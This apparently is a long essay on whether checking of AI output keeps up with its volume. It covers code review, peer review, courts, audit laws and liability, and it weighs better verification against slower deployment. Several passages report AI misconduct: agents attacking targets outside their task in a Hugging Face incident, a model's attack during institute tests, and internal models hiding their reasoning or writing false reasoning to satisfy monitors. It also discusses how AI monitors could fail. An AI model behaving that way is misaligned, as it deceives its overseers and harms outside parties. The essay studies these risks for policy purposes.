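Automated review has grown even faster than code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, reports that GitHub's Copilot has done more than 60 million code reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year, and that an AI agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. But the number of reviews alone doesn't show whether checking has kept pace with output.

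Adopting AI review tools did not remove the queue for human review. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, 79.1% of firms had adopted such tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments. An AI reviewer's comments may improve a change, but the change still has to wait for a person if company rules require a person's approval. The queue might have been longer without the tools, but the adoption figure can't show whether it would have been, because it doesn't compare firms with AI review to similar firms without it.

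Jellyfish ran a comparison of this kind on itself by turning on an AI reviewer for 18 of its engineers. It reports that they completed more than twice as many pull requests without working more or writing more code. This is the clearest case here of an AI check raising capacity, but the trial was small and Jellyfish sells engineering analytics. Since the engineers wrote no more code, they must have divided it into more pull requests or abandoned fewer of them. Smaller changes are easier to review, so this may be a real improvement, but it doesn't mean the team finished twice as much work. Jellyfish warns that more pull requests don't automatically mean more productivity.

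Automated testing is a less encouraging example. Many companies use a service that builds and tests their program whenever someone submits a change. One such service, CircleCI, analysed 28 million of these runs, according to the publisher O'Reilly. The number of runs rose by 59%, but the median team's runs on the main branch, which holds approved code, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years.

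The machines handled the volume, since running 59% more tests mostly means paying for more computers, but somebody has to deal with the failures. A team that once had 1,000 runs would now have 1,590, and about 460 of them would fail. Checks that are easy to run can therefore create a lot of work later. The figures don't establish how typical this is, because a minority of teams with many agents could account for most of the growth in runs while the median team hardly changed.

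### Shorter reviews in open-source projects

In Chen and Stratton's firms, reviews became slower and more detailed. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found the reverse among 669 developers in 103 open-source projects, where reviewers are often volunteers. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after the projects began to use AI agents. Someone who compared only reviews before and after adoption would conclude that agents make reviewers careless.

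But Awan also followed 228 developers in projects without agent activity, and their reviews changed similarly. If approvals become 20% faster in both groups, there is no difference to attribute to the agents. The changes that did seem to come from the agents were improvements. Developers tested somewhat more, and their pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Longer descriptions could help a reviewer understand a change, but if an AI wrote them, they could simply be more text to read.

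One weakness of the comparison is that developers on the other projects, which had no visible agent activity, may still have used AI tools in ways that left no trace. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), a related study of open-source projects, also had to infer adoption from public records, and dated it from a project's first pull request generated by an agent. A developer who had been pasting in code from a chatbot for a year would count as someone who hadn't adopted agents. If AI affected both groups, the "wider changes in software development" that Awan uses to explain the laxer reviews could include AI.

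Open-source reviewers got through their work partly by examining each change less closely, while the firms in Chen and Stratton's study let changes wait. The difference may be that employers can tell staff to spend more hours on review, but projects can't require that of volunteers. If time to approval were the only measure, the open-source projects would have seemed to be keeping up and the firms would not.

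### Peer review

Scientific conferences face the same choice between delay and thinner reviews, but they can't delay papers because their dates are fixed. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, Gan found that the number of reviews had kept pace with submissions, at about four per paper since 2021. One likely reason is that conferences recruit many reviewers from the people who submit papers, so more submissions also bring more reviewers.

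The average length of reviews has fallen since 2022, and reviewers have become less confident in their judgments. Both changes would follow if the conference had to recruit less experienced reviewers or send papers to reviewers outside their specialty, but neither proves that the reviews are worse, since a short review can be good. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated. If these were spread evenly, a paper with four reviews would have about 3.2 written at least partly by a person.

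Gan also looked for a sign of strain that would fit the checked-share equation. Machines can do more of the checking for papers that report benchmark scores than for papers that rest on proofs, so reviewers' scores for the proof papers should have become worse at predicting later citations. Gan found no such difference between the two kinds of paper. But ICLR reviewers read both kinds, so a shortage of time might have affected both equally, and citations are a rough measure of whether a paper is correct.

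A more direct sign comes from errors that any reader could have found. According to a study cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, about one in twenty of the papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS (another machine-learning conference) and USENIX Security contained at least two references that were probably invented. Several reviewers had approved each of these papers. The figure shows that reviewers now need to check for invented references and often didn't. It doesn't show that reviewers used to be more careful, because hardly anyone submitted invented references before language models.

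In a study of two million preprints, researchers who began using language models increased their output by between 24% and 89%, depending on their field and background. The preprint repository arXiv responded by restricting submissions. In 2025 its computer-science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not been peer reviewed, and in October 2026 it limited every submitter to two papers a month. At that rate, one person would need about 30 years to submit the 722 papers that OpenAI released in a day. The limit suggests that arXiv's screeners were not keeping up, even though they check papers only lightly.

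### Patents and courts

Patent offices can let applications wait, but they must also decide how long an examiner spends on each. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that the Japanese trade press linked the surge to AI tools that make drafting cheaper. One month of data doesn't establish a trend, and the figure doesn't show how examiners handled the extra applications.

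Patent examiners who win promotion have fewer hours to review each application. Earlier research found that after promotion they tend to search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. This evidence predates generative AI, but it is stronger than most studies of AI in one respect. It compares the same people doing the same job before and after a known change in the time allowed, so differences between careful and careless examiners can't explain the result. A patent office that responds to a surge in applications by shortening each examination should expect to approve more applications that it ought to reject.

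The best-documented problem in the courts is invented case law. Since a lawyer in New York filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited cases a chatbot had made up, judges have issued a growing number of decisions about false citations. In the US state of Georgia, neither the lawyer who filed a set of citations nor the trial court caught that the cases didn't exist, and the court relied on them in its order. An appeals court noticed and overturned the order in June 2025.

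The rise in such decisions could come from more fabrication, better detection or both. Judges who have read about the problem are more likely to look for it. The number of decisions can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers now write with AI or how many invented cases have gone unnoticed.

These failures also don't fit the model of Catalini, Hui and Wu very well. Looking up a case takes a minute or two and costs almost nothing compared with the value of a lawsuit, so checking citations belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone. The lawyers and the Georgia court could easily have checked but didn't, perhaps because invented cases used to be too rare to worry about. A court could have a program look up every citation when a lawyer files a document, and the cost would barely rise with the number of filings. That would catch invented cases, but a judge would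 still have to read the real ones to see whether they support the lawyer's argument.

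## What a larger checking capacity would require

A program that looks up every legal citation needs a reliable list of real cases, and someone has to maintain the list and deal with the filings that fail the check. Other kinds of checking similarly need records of what is correct, people to judge what a program can't, and rules that make a particular person or company responsible for the check. Mathematics written in Lean already has much of this, but most other fields don't.

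### Shared definitions and records of failure

Experts check a definition in Mathlib once, and everyone who later writes a Lean proof can rely on it. Programmers could share test cases in the same way, such as the tests for 1900 and 2000 that every leap-year function needs.

Tests for harder work depend on knowing how earlier work failed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* separates data that help an AI do a task from data that help people check it, such as logs of errors and near misses. A company whose software suggests drug doses could test each new version on every wrong dose suggested by earlier ones. But the company has a reason to keep these cases private, because a rival without them has to discover the same errors, perhaps by harming patients. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect companies to share too little, and want governments to treat records of ground truth as a public good. They propose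 public money for certified datasets, for registries of how decisions in each industry turned out, and for independent testers who publish the flaws they find.

They also want open benchmarks, but models can learn the answers in training, as they did with some of the answers in SWE-bench Verified. Definitions and reports of past failures stay useful when they are public, but test questions need a custodian who keeps them secret and doesn't train models. The money also has to cover experts' time, because AI can write definitions faster than experts check them, as happened with the sporadic groups in the Tau Ceti library.

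### Papers that show their evidence

A producer can make an output easier to check by supplying the evidence with it. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that science now needs this because AI has made plausible papers easy to write. Writing one used to take months of skilled work, which discouraged many people from submitting bad papers. But reviewers still have to work out from the prose which evidence supports which claim.

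Ma proposes that authors publish a *blueprint* with each paper, a diagram whose boxes contain claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and whose arrows show which boxes support or contradict others. If a paper claimed that a teaching method raises test scores, its blueprint would link that claim to the scores and to the assumption that both groups of pupils started at the same level. One reviewer could check the scores while another examined the assumption. A reviewer who doubts a claim attaches an objection to its box, and the author answers it or downgrades the claim. Software warns about any claim that the author has marked as supported without linking anything to it.

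The idea comes from Lean, where a similar diagram let many people, including non-experts, work on separate parts of one long proof. But Lean checks each part of a proof, and no program can do that for a claim about teaching.

Whether a blueprint saves work depends on how many people use it. If it takes the author 12 hours to write and saves each reader who checks the paper an hour and a half, eight readers must check the paper to make up the author's time. For a conference paper with four reviewers, the blueprint would take more time than it saved unless later readers checked the paper too. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Ma has built a working prototype but describes the saving as a hypothesis, and suggests comparing how many errors reviewers find with blueprints and with ordinary papers.

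Ma thinks earlier attempts to publish research in a structured form stalled because authors did the extra work and got nothing for it. AI agents can now do much of that work, but this undermines half of the proposal, because if an AI can produce a convincing blueprint in a minute, blueprints won't restore the effort that used to discourage bad papers. They can still make checking easier, since a reviewer can open one cited study and see whether it supports the claim it is linked to. A second weakness is that an author can hide the hardest part of an argument in a single large box, and the software can't detect whether the argument has been divided sensibly. Ma accepts both weaknesses and leaves the final judgment to the reviewer.

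### What a signature proves

A *digital signature* is a code that a producer calculates from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. If someone changes even one character of the file, the signature no longer matches.

A valid signature therefore shows who vouched for a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are right. If OpenAI had signed the three manuscripts it withdrew in October, the signatures would have been valid despite the mathematical error.

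Signatures are more useful for connecting one check to another. A hospital that relies on an audit needs to know that the model writing its discharge letters is the one the auditors tested, and a signed record of the model's version can confirm this. Signed logs also make it harder for a company to rewrite the record after an accident. Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend storing such records on blockchains, which are shared ledgers designed so that no one can change old entries undetected. (Catalini also co-created Diem, a digital currency project.) But a blockchain preserves false entries too, so somebody still has to check each record when it is made.

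In 2026 the tools for recording origin are most developed for pictures and sound. Camera makers and software companies share a standard, C2PA, for signing images and recording edits. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's AI Transparency Act requires generative AI providers to let users add a visible label to AI-made images, video and audio. That requirement doesn't cover text such as an AI-written legal brief.

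### Computing power for checks

Some checks need little computing. The proof checker nanoda, for example, checked the full Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in under half an hour. Using AI models to investigate other AI models can take far more. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate an incident at Hugging Face in which an OpenAI model had taken part in an attack. OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided both the credits, free of charge, and the model METR used. That model came from the same family as the attacker, so it might share the attacker's blind spots.

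Public money could reduce this dependence. ArcaMax reports that a federal draft bill from June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, in addition to licence fees from verifiers. Each year's $100 million would buy the computing for 250 investigations of this size if the centre spent nothing on staff.

### Time to check

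Employers pay for most human checking, but many don't reward it. Fahn and Li, in an essay on AI in organisations, argue that managers can see how many documents someone produces but can't easily see how carefully they checked them. AI makes it easy to produce more documents, so people shift their effort away from checking. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report that cited papers that don't exist.

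Fahn and Li want firms to promote people who catch subtle errors or challenge plausible but wrong conclusions. This would help, but rewarding objections also encourages unnecessary ones. Firms could limit those by planting errors among correct work and counting false alarms as well as catches. The essay also recommends moving effort earlier, by agreeing on tests and requirements before an AI writes anything.

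If firms do neither, Fahn and Li expect them to break work into standard pieces that are easy to measure. A manager could then confirm that a consultant had completed every section of a template, but not that the advice was good.

### The missing junior loop

Trained reviewers have to come from somewhere. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that people learn to judge work by first doing the routine parts of it beside an expert, who shows them which details matter. If AI does the routine parts more cheaply, firms hire fewer juniors and later have fewer experts. They call this the *missing junior loop*. In a simplified version of their model, experience eventually settles at

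(*T*ₘ + *σT*ₛ) / *d*

where *T*ₘ is the time people spend on routine work, *T*ₛ is the time they spend on simulated practice, *σ* is the value of a simulated hour compared with a real one, and *d* is the share of experience that fades or leaves each year.

Suppose a team's juniors do 1,000 hours of routine work a year, and the team loses a tenth of its accumulated experience each year. Its experience levels off at 10,000 hours. If AI does 60% of the routine work instead, experience eventually falls to 4,000 hours, but after five years the team still has about three quarters of its original experience. Managers could therefore cut junior jobs and see no harm until long afterwards. If an hour of simulation builds half as much experience as an hour of real work, the team needs 1,200 hours of simulation a year to replace the 600 hours it lost.

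The studies of endoscopists and pilots support the idea that skill depends on recent practice. Chen and Stratton's study of code review also supports it, since the reviewers usually knew the code already.

The evidence that AI is removing junior jobs is weaker. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* quotes Catalini as saying that "the ladder is breaking" and cites the payroll finding that Gan considers unsettled. Nobody has yet shown that a profession lost its ability to check work because AI replaced its juniors, and such a loss would take years to observe.

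Juniors may also learn by correcting AI drafts, or by practising on simulated cases that reveal the right answer immediately instead of years later. Catalini, Hui and Wu favour public funding for such "flight simulators for work". Simulations can teach only the kinds of error that their designers know about, so employers would be wise to keep some real work for trainees as well. This adds some expense now, but having nobody who can review the work in ten years would be more expensive.

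Experts face a related problem that the paper calls the *codifier's curse*. Their corrections to an AI's output become training data for a system that may replace them. An expert who refuses to provide corrections gains little, because another will accept the money. This can benefit users, since the corrections may produce a better automated checker. But it becomes dangerous if fewer people train as reviewers and the checker is then used on outputs with errors unlike those in its training data.

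### Who pays when an unchecked output does harm

A company will check too little if other people bear most of the cost of its mistakes. Suppose a check costs $5 and catches every error, and 1% of reports contain an error that does $2,000 of harm. Each check then prevents $20 of harm on average. If the company pays for only a tenth of the harm, the check saves it only $2, so it will skip it. The check covers its cost only if the company pays for at least a quarter of the harm.

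Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore propose making companies liable for the AI systems they deploy. A company whose systems exceed a certain level of autonomy would have to buy insurance or set aside capital in proportion to the possible harm. An insurer could charge companies less if they check more, but it needs data to set the price, so the three want governments to require standard incident reports and usable logs first. They accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest disasters.

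The plan also includes *safe harbours*, which give legal protection to companies that use independent audits, records of origin and ways to reverse an AI's actions. Too much protection would discourage companies from checking. If an audit certificate reduced the example company's share of the harm from 30% to 10%, the company would stop checking its reports.

California's legislature faced this choice with SB 813, a bill about organisations that verify AI systems. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the original plan, in which companies would volunteer for certification in exchange for some protection from lawsuits. An early version required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. In the final text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is relevant to such a case but doesn't decide it.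 The change keeps the incentive to check outputs but gives companies less reason to volunteer.

A revised EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so a client who paid for a report full of invented references would have to rely on the contract.

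### Laws on audits and incident reports

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from requiring AI companies to document their safety processes toward requiring them to show that the processes work. The Illinois law is the clearest example in the United States.

| Law | Status | Main provisions on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
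| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Incident reports to the state's emergency office; protection for whistleblowers |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Criteria for expert verifiers by 2028; compulsory registration of AI auditors from 2029 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | In a House committee in September 2026 | Yearly audits; licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
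| EU AI Act | In force, with duties phased in | Evaluations and reports of serious incidents for the most capable general-purpose models |

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires outside audits of very large online platforms. Under the EU's AI Act, however, providers assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses the law lists, such as hiring software.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than a set amount of computation. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit tests whether the company complied with the law and followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

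The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill whose sponsors include two Republicans and two Democrats, would require a harder assessment than Illinois's, which auditors can complete with a checklist. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a licensed verifier would judge whether the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could restrict the model. This assessment is closer to what the public wants to know, but Cotra's objection applies because auditors do not yet have a standard way to make it.

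LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. Unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill also contains a clause meant to override the Illinois act and similar state laws.

Incident reporting is further along, but the rules omit many near misses. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, or 24 if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The attack by Mythos 5 during the UK institute's tests would probably not have qualified, since nobody was hurt and the model wasn't deceiving its own developer. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2029. Insurers and other developers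 would learn little from those summaries about how accidents begin.

### Verifiers and their clients

The federal bill and SB 813 both draw on a proposal for *independent verification organisations*. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the proposed model, in which the government decides what AI systems must achieve, competing private organisations check whether the systems achieve it, and companies choose whether to take part. Fathom campaigns for this model. In 2026 Virginia ordered a study of it, Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot, and a bill in the Minnesota Legislature proposed licensing verifiers.

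Competition among verifiers could improve their methods, but it could also reward leniency if the companies they examine choose and pay them. California lets a verifier accept a normal market fee from its client but forbids any fee that depends on the result. Illinois has the same rule and also bans financial interests between auditor and client. Under these rules, a company could still replace an auditor for being strict.

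Fathom answers that the government would hold licensed verifiers accountable for real outcomes. That accountability may come too late for catastrophes, since a careless verifier could have a perfect record until the first disaster. The June draft would also have shielded verifiers from some liability, as IAPP reports, which would have removed one of their reasons to be careful. The July bill instead requires Congress's audit office to report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

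A public agency could address the problem more directly by assigning verifiers to companies and collecting the fees itself. It could also test verifiers on models with planted flaws and renew licences only for verifiers that find enough of the flaws. California's agency has until 2028 to write its criteria and could include such a test.

BSA, a software industry trade association, called California's framework premature because the state doesn't generally require private companies to have AI audits. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), BSA also feared that separate state rules would conflict with national and international standards still in development. OpenAI supported both California bills.

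### Small firms and people who ignore the rules

An audit costs a small firm a larger share of its revenue than a large one. A $200,000 audit takes 20% of the revenue of a firm that earns $1 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $1 billion. The audit laws largely avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act's audits, for example, would apply only to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

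Catalini, Hui and Wu's insurance requirement is harder on small firms because it depends on how autonomous an AI system is, not on the size of the company using it. A new firm also has no record of past failures to show an insurer. Public libraries of failures would help, so governments should probably fund them before making insurance compulsory. Blueprints could also burden small research groups if conferences demanded them without making reviews shorter.

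Neither proposal can make everyone cooperate. A paper mill, which sells fake research papers, won't buy insurance, and it can fake a blueprint. Ma points out that more reliable AI wouldn't solve this either, since anyone can keep using a less reliable system. The rules therefore work best where someone controls entry. A conference can refuse papers without evidence, and a court can refuse filings whose citations it can't find. Catalini, Hui and Wu propose that democracies similarly keep uncertified AI services out of their markets.

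Whoever controls entry still needs to examine some submissions closely. If faking the evidence saves $100 of work and a conference carefully checks 5% of papers, faking is unprofitable only if the penalty costs a cheat more than $2,000. A ban from future conferences could harm an honest researcher's career by far more than that, but it means little to someone who can return under another name. A signed record of who submitted a paper does help here, if the conference ties each signature to a real person.

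## Better verification or slower deployment

Building more checking capacity takes years, but AI developers release new models every few months.

Suppose a company's AI writes 1,000 reports a month and its staff can check only 400, so 600 go into use unchecked. The company can respond in three ways:

- It can hire reviewers or improve its tools until it can check all 1,000.
- It can have the AI write only 500, which leaves 100 unchecked.
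- It can use a report only after someone has checked it. It would then use 400 this month, and more as its capacity grows.

Developers and governments have the same options for whole models. They can improve tests and audits, or slow the training and release of new models. They can also adopt *conditional deployment*, in which a developer releases a model only after producing specified evidence that it is safe enough.

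Catalini, Hui and Wu mostly want to make checking cheaper, for example with public records of failures and simulators for training reviewers. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio wants AI companies to slow down. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he asks staff who care about safety to quit, arguing that safety work inside the companies isn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes that developers take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. He adds that this doesn't mean halting training.

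### What a delay costs and what it buys

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a new treatment would save 50,000 lives a year, delaying it by six months would mean 25,000 deaths it could have prevented. But a developer can delay a model's public release without delaying the treatment, by giving medical researchers access first. Most uses of AI also have nothing to do with cures, and Amodei's company sells the technology he is making forecasts about.

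A delay used for testing is worthwhile if

chance of a serious fault × chance that the extra tests find it × harm avoided > cost of the delay

For example, suppose a three-month delay costs $300 million in lost benefits, the model has a 1% chance of a serious fault, and the extra tests would find half of such faults. The delay is worthwhile if the fault would do more than $60 billion of harm. If the tests would find only 5% of such faults, the harm would have to exceed $600 billion. Better tests therefore strengthen the case for slower deployment.

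Amodei makes a similar point about the 2023 calls for a pause, which he thought made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't estimate the size of that reduction, which matters most in the calculation.

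Supporters of faster deployment can answer that using a model reveals faults that tests miss. A test is unlikely to reveal, for example, that an AI agent deletes a customer's data in one of every 100,000 tasks. Suppose the agent carries out 10 million tasks a month. A developer that first releases it to customers who account for 1% of those tasks has a 63% chance of seeing at least one deletion in the first month. About one customer would lose data that month, compared with about 100 after a full release.

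A gradual release like this works well for faults that customers notice and someone can repair. It does little to catch a slightly wrong drug dose that no one questions, and it is a poor way to find a fault that would cause a disaster the first time it appeared.

### Whether the developer that waits gets overtaken

A developer that waits may also lose its place to a competitor that doesn't wait. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's terms on safety grounds. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but Anthropic's refusal didn't keep AI out of those networks.

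Fear of being overtaken also affects the whole industry. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) says companies keep building without a reliable way to align their models because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applies the argument to countries, calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

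Bengio rejects these arguments. He says that the United States, China and the companies are all unprepared to build such AI safely. If a loss of control would be equally bad whoever caused it, it matters little who builds such AI first. This is a good answer to the argument about losing control, but a weaker one to the fear that a government would deliberately use powerful AI against others.

The race argument also doesn't show that everyone should hurry. If one company's caution achieves little because its rivals carry on, a rule that binds all of them would achieve more. Amodei accepts this, and wants democratic governments to help companies coordinate and then to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies can also influence each other without a rule. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them,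 and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. This seems likely to work best for practices that outsiders can see, such as hosting evaluators, because a job candidate can't easily tell whether a company cut its internal testing from six weeks to three.

Bengio is asking staff to leave these companies and work on projects such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. His appeal depends on whether cautious people have more influence inside the companies or outside them. He concedes that staff have far more information and resources than the public. If they leave, their former employers may check models less carefully, at least for a while. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, so people who leave have somewhere to go, but its work won't make next year's commercial models safer unless their developers adopt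 it.

### When checking comes too late

Unlike a faulty report, a model can't be withdrawn once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. Amodei fears another kind of irreversible harm. In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. With the invented figures above, that harm would justify a three-month delay if the tests find half of serious faults, but perhaps not if they find only 5%.

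The reply is that most AI systems can't do great and lasting harm. A rule that treated every release as irreversible would delay spelling checkers as well as models that can hack autonomously. The argument supports restraint on models that could do such harm, so someone has to measure models' abilities first.

Slower deployment also gives people time to learn how to check AI output. Suppose output grows by 50% a year and checking capacity by 10%. A company that checks 60% of its output today will check only about 24% after three years. Limiting output growth to 10% a year would keep the share at 60%. But slower growth doesn't train anyone by itself. A company that delays its releases while cutting junior jobs could end up with fewer people able to check the next model.

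Advocates of restraint worry most about a sudden failure. A researcher quoted by Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* predicts that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, and that many current safety methods will then stop working. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy monitors. If checking fails once models reach a certain level of ability, good results from weaker models would give little warning.

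How worrying this is depends on the check. A proof kernel rejects an invalid step however clever its author is, whereas an AI judge catches fewer errors when the author is a strong model. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, proposes monitoring AI agents with AI systems that try to understand the world without pursuing goals of their own. Such a monitor would have less reason to cooperate with a deceptive agent, but it could still make the same honest mistakes as the agent. Bengio says that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people, so he sees the prospect of better AI monitors as a reason to slow down now.

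### Training, release, use and volume

Restraint can apply to different things, and the arguments for one kind often don't support another.

| What someone limits | Example | Harm it can prevent | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A court order against developing new models | Accidents during development and later use | Harm from existing models |
| Release | OpenAI's delay of Astra | Misuse by outsiders | Accidents inside the company |
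| Particular uses | Limits on who can use a model's strongest hacking skills | Misuse in that field | Mistakes in other fields |
| Volume | arXiv's limit of two papers a month per person | A flood of work that nobody has checked | A single disastrous output |

In November Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem. Others want to stop training new models, and some have discussed keeping future ones for internal use only. Her sources are anonymous and outsiders can't test the models, so the report is stronger evidence of what staff believe than of how dangerous the models are.

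OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility starts in training. It also pointed out that it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

Recent events support Anthropic's point. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists several incidents during testing, including the attack on Hugging Face and breaches of OpenAI's internal systems. A ban on releasing those models would not have prevented them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release a model it calls Model 2, but used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. If developers train later models on such data, some of Model 2's mistakes could reach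 the public anyway.

However, keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from using it to attack hospitals. Anthropic's reply is a good reason to add controls inside the company, but it isn't a reason to release the model.

Limits on training cover both dangers, and on 12 November four nonprofits asked a court to impose them. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). They want a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They rely on California's unfair competition law and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems. The complaint also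 calls it unlawful to develop superintelligence or AI that improves itself (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). As of the day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

The complaint quotes executives' warnings about catastrophe. These warnings show that the companies knew of the danger, but they don't measure it, and the judge would have no settled method for doing so. An order against five companies also wouldn't bind developers in China. And unless the order specified what evidence would end the halt, better verification wouldn't allow the companies to resume.

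A limit on training could instead set a maximum level of ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist suggests that developers compare models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *q*)

Here *q* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to 1/4 lowers the perplexity to 4, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki wants the measure to inform shared safety standards, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hopes the industry will agree on common limits. One METR employee, speaking personally, considers this measure better than computing power because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of it.

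In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the proposal but points out that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. By this measure, GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, because nearly all the progress in between came from later stages. A limit on perplexity would have done little to slow that progress. Scores also depend on how a model divides text into pieces and on which text the test uses, which makes companies hard to compare. Since nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity, no one knows where a safe limit would be.

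### The cryptography findings

Better verification can't prevent harm from an output that is dangerous because it is correct. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A method for breaking a code can be easy to check, since it works if it reveals the secret message, but verifying the method would confirm that it is dangerous.

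In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards so that their commercial and internal models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures limit publication and one kind of use, but the statement doesn't announce any limit on training.

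This delay is meant to give organisations time to switch to newer *post-quantum* standards, which rely on different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

They argue against slowing the research itself, because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who says that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a strong argument for looking for weaknesses. It also means that keeping a weakness secret helps only for a limited time, since somebody else may find it.

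The secrecy also prevents outside cryptographers from checking Anthropic and OpenAI's claim that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies could reduce this problem by letting a few independent experts examine the findings in confidence and publish only their conclusion.

### When a release waits for evidence

In conditional deployment, someone first states what the developer has to show, ideally before testing begins. The developer then gathers the evidence, and someone judges whether it is sufficient. If it isn't, the developer delays the model's release or limits it to a small group of users.

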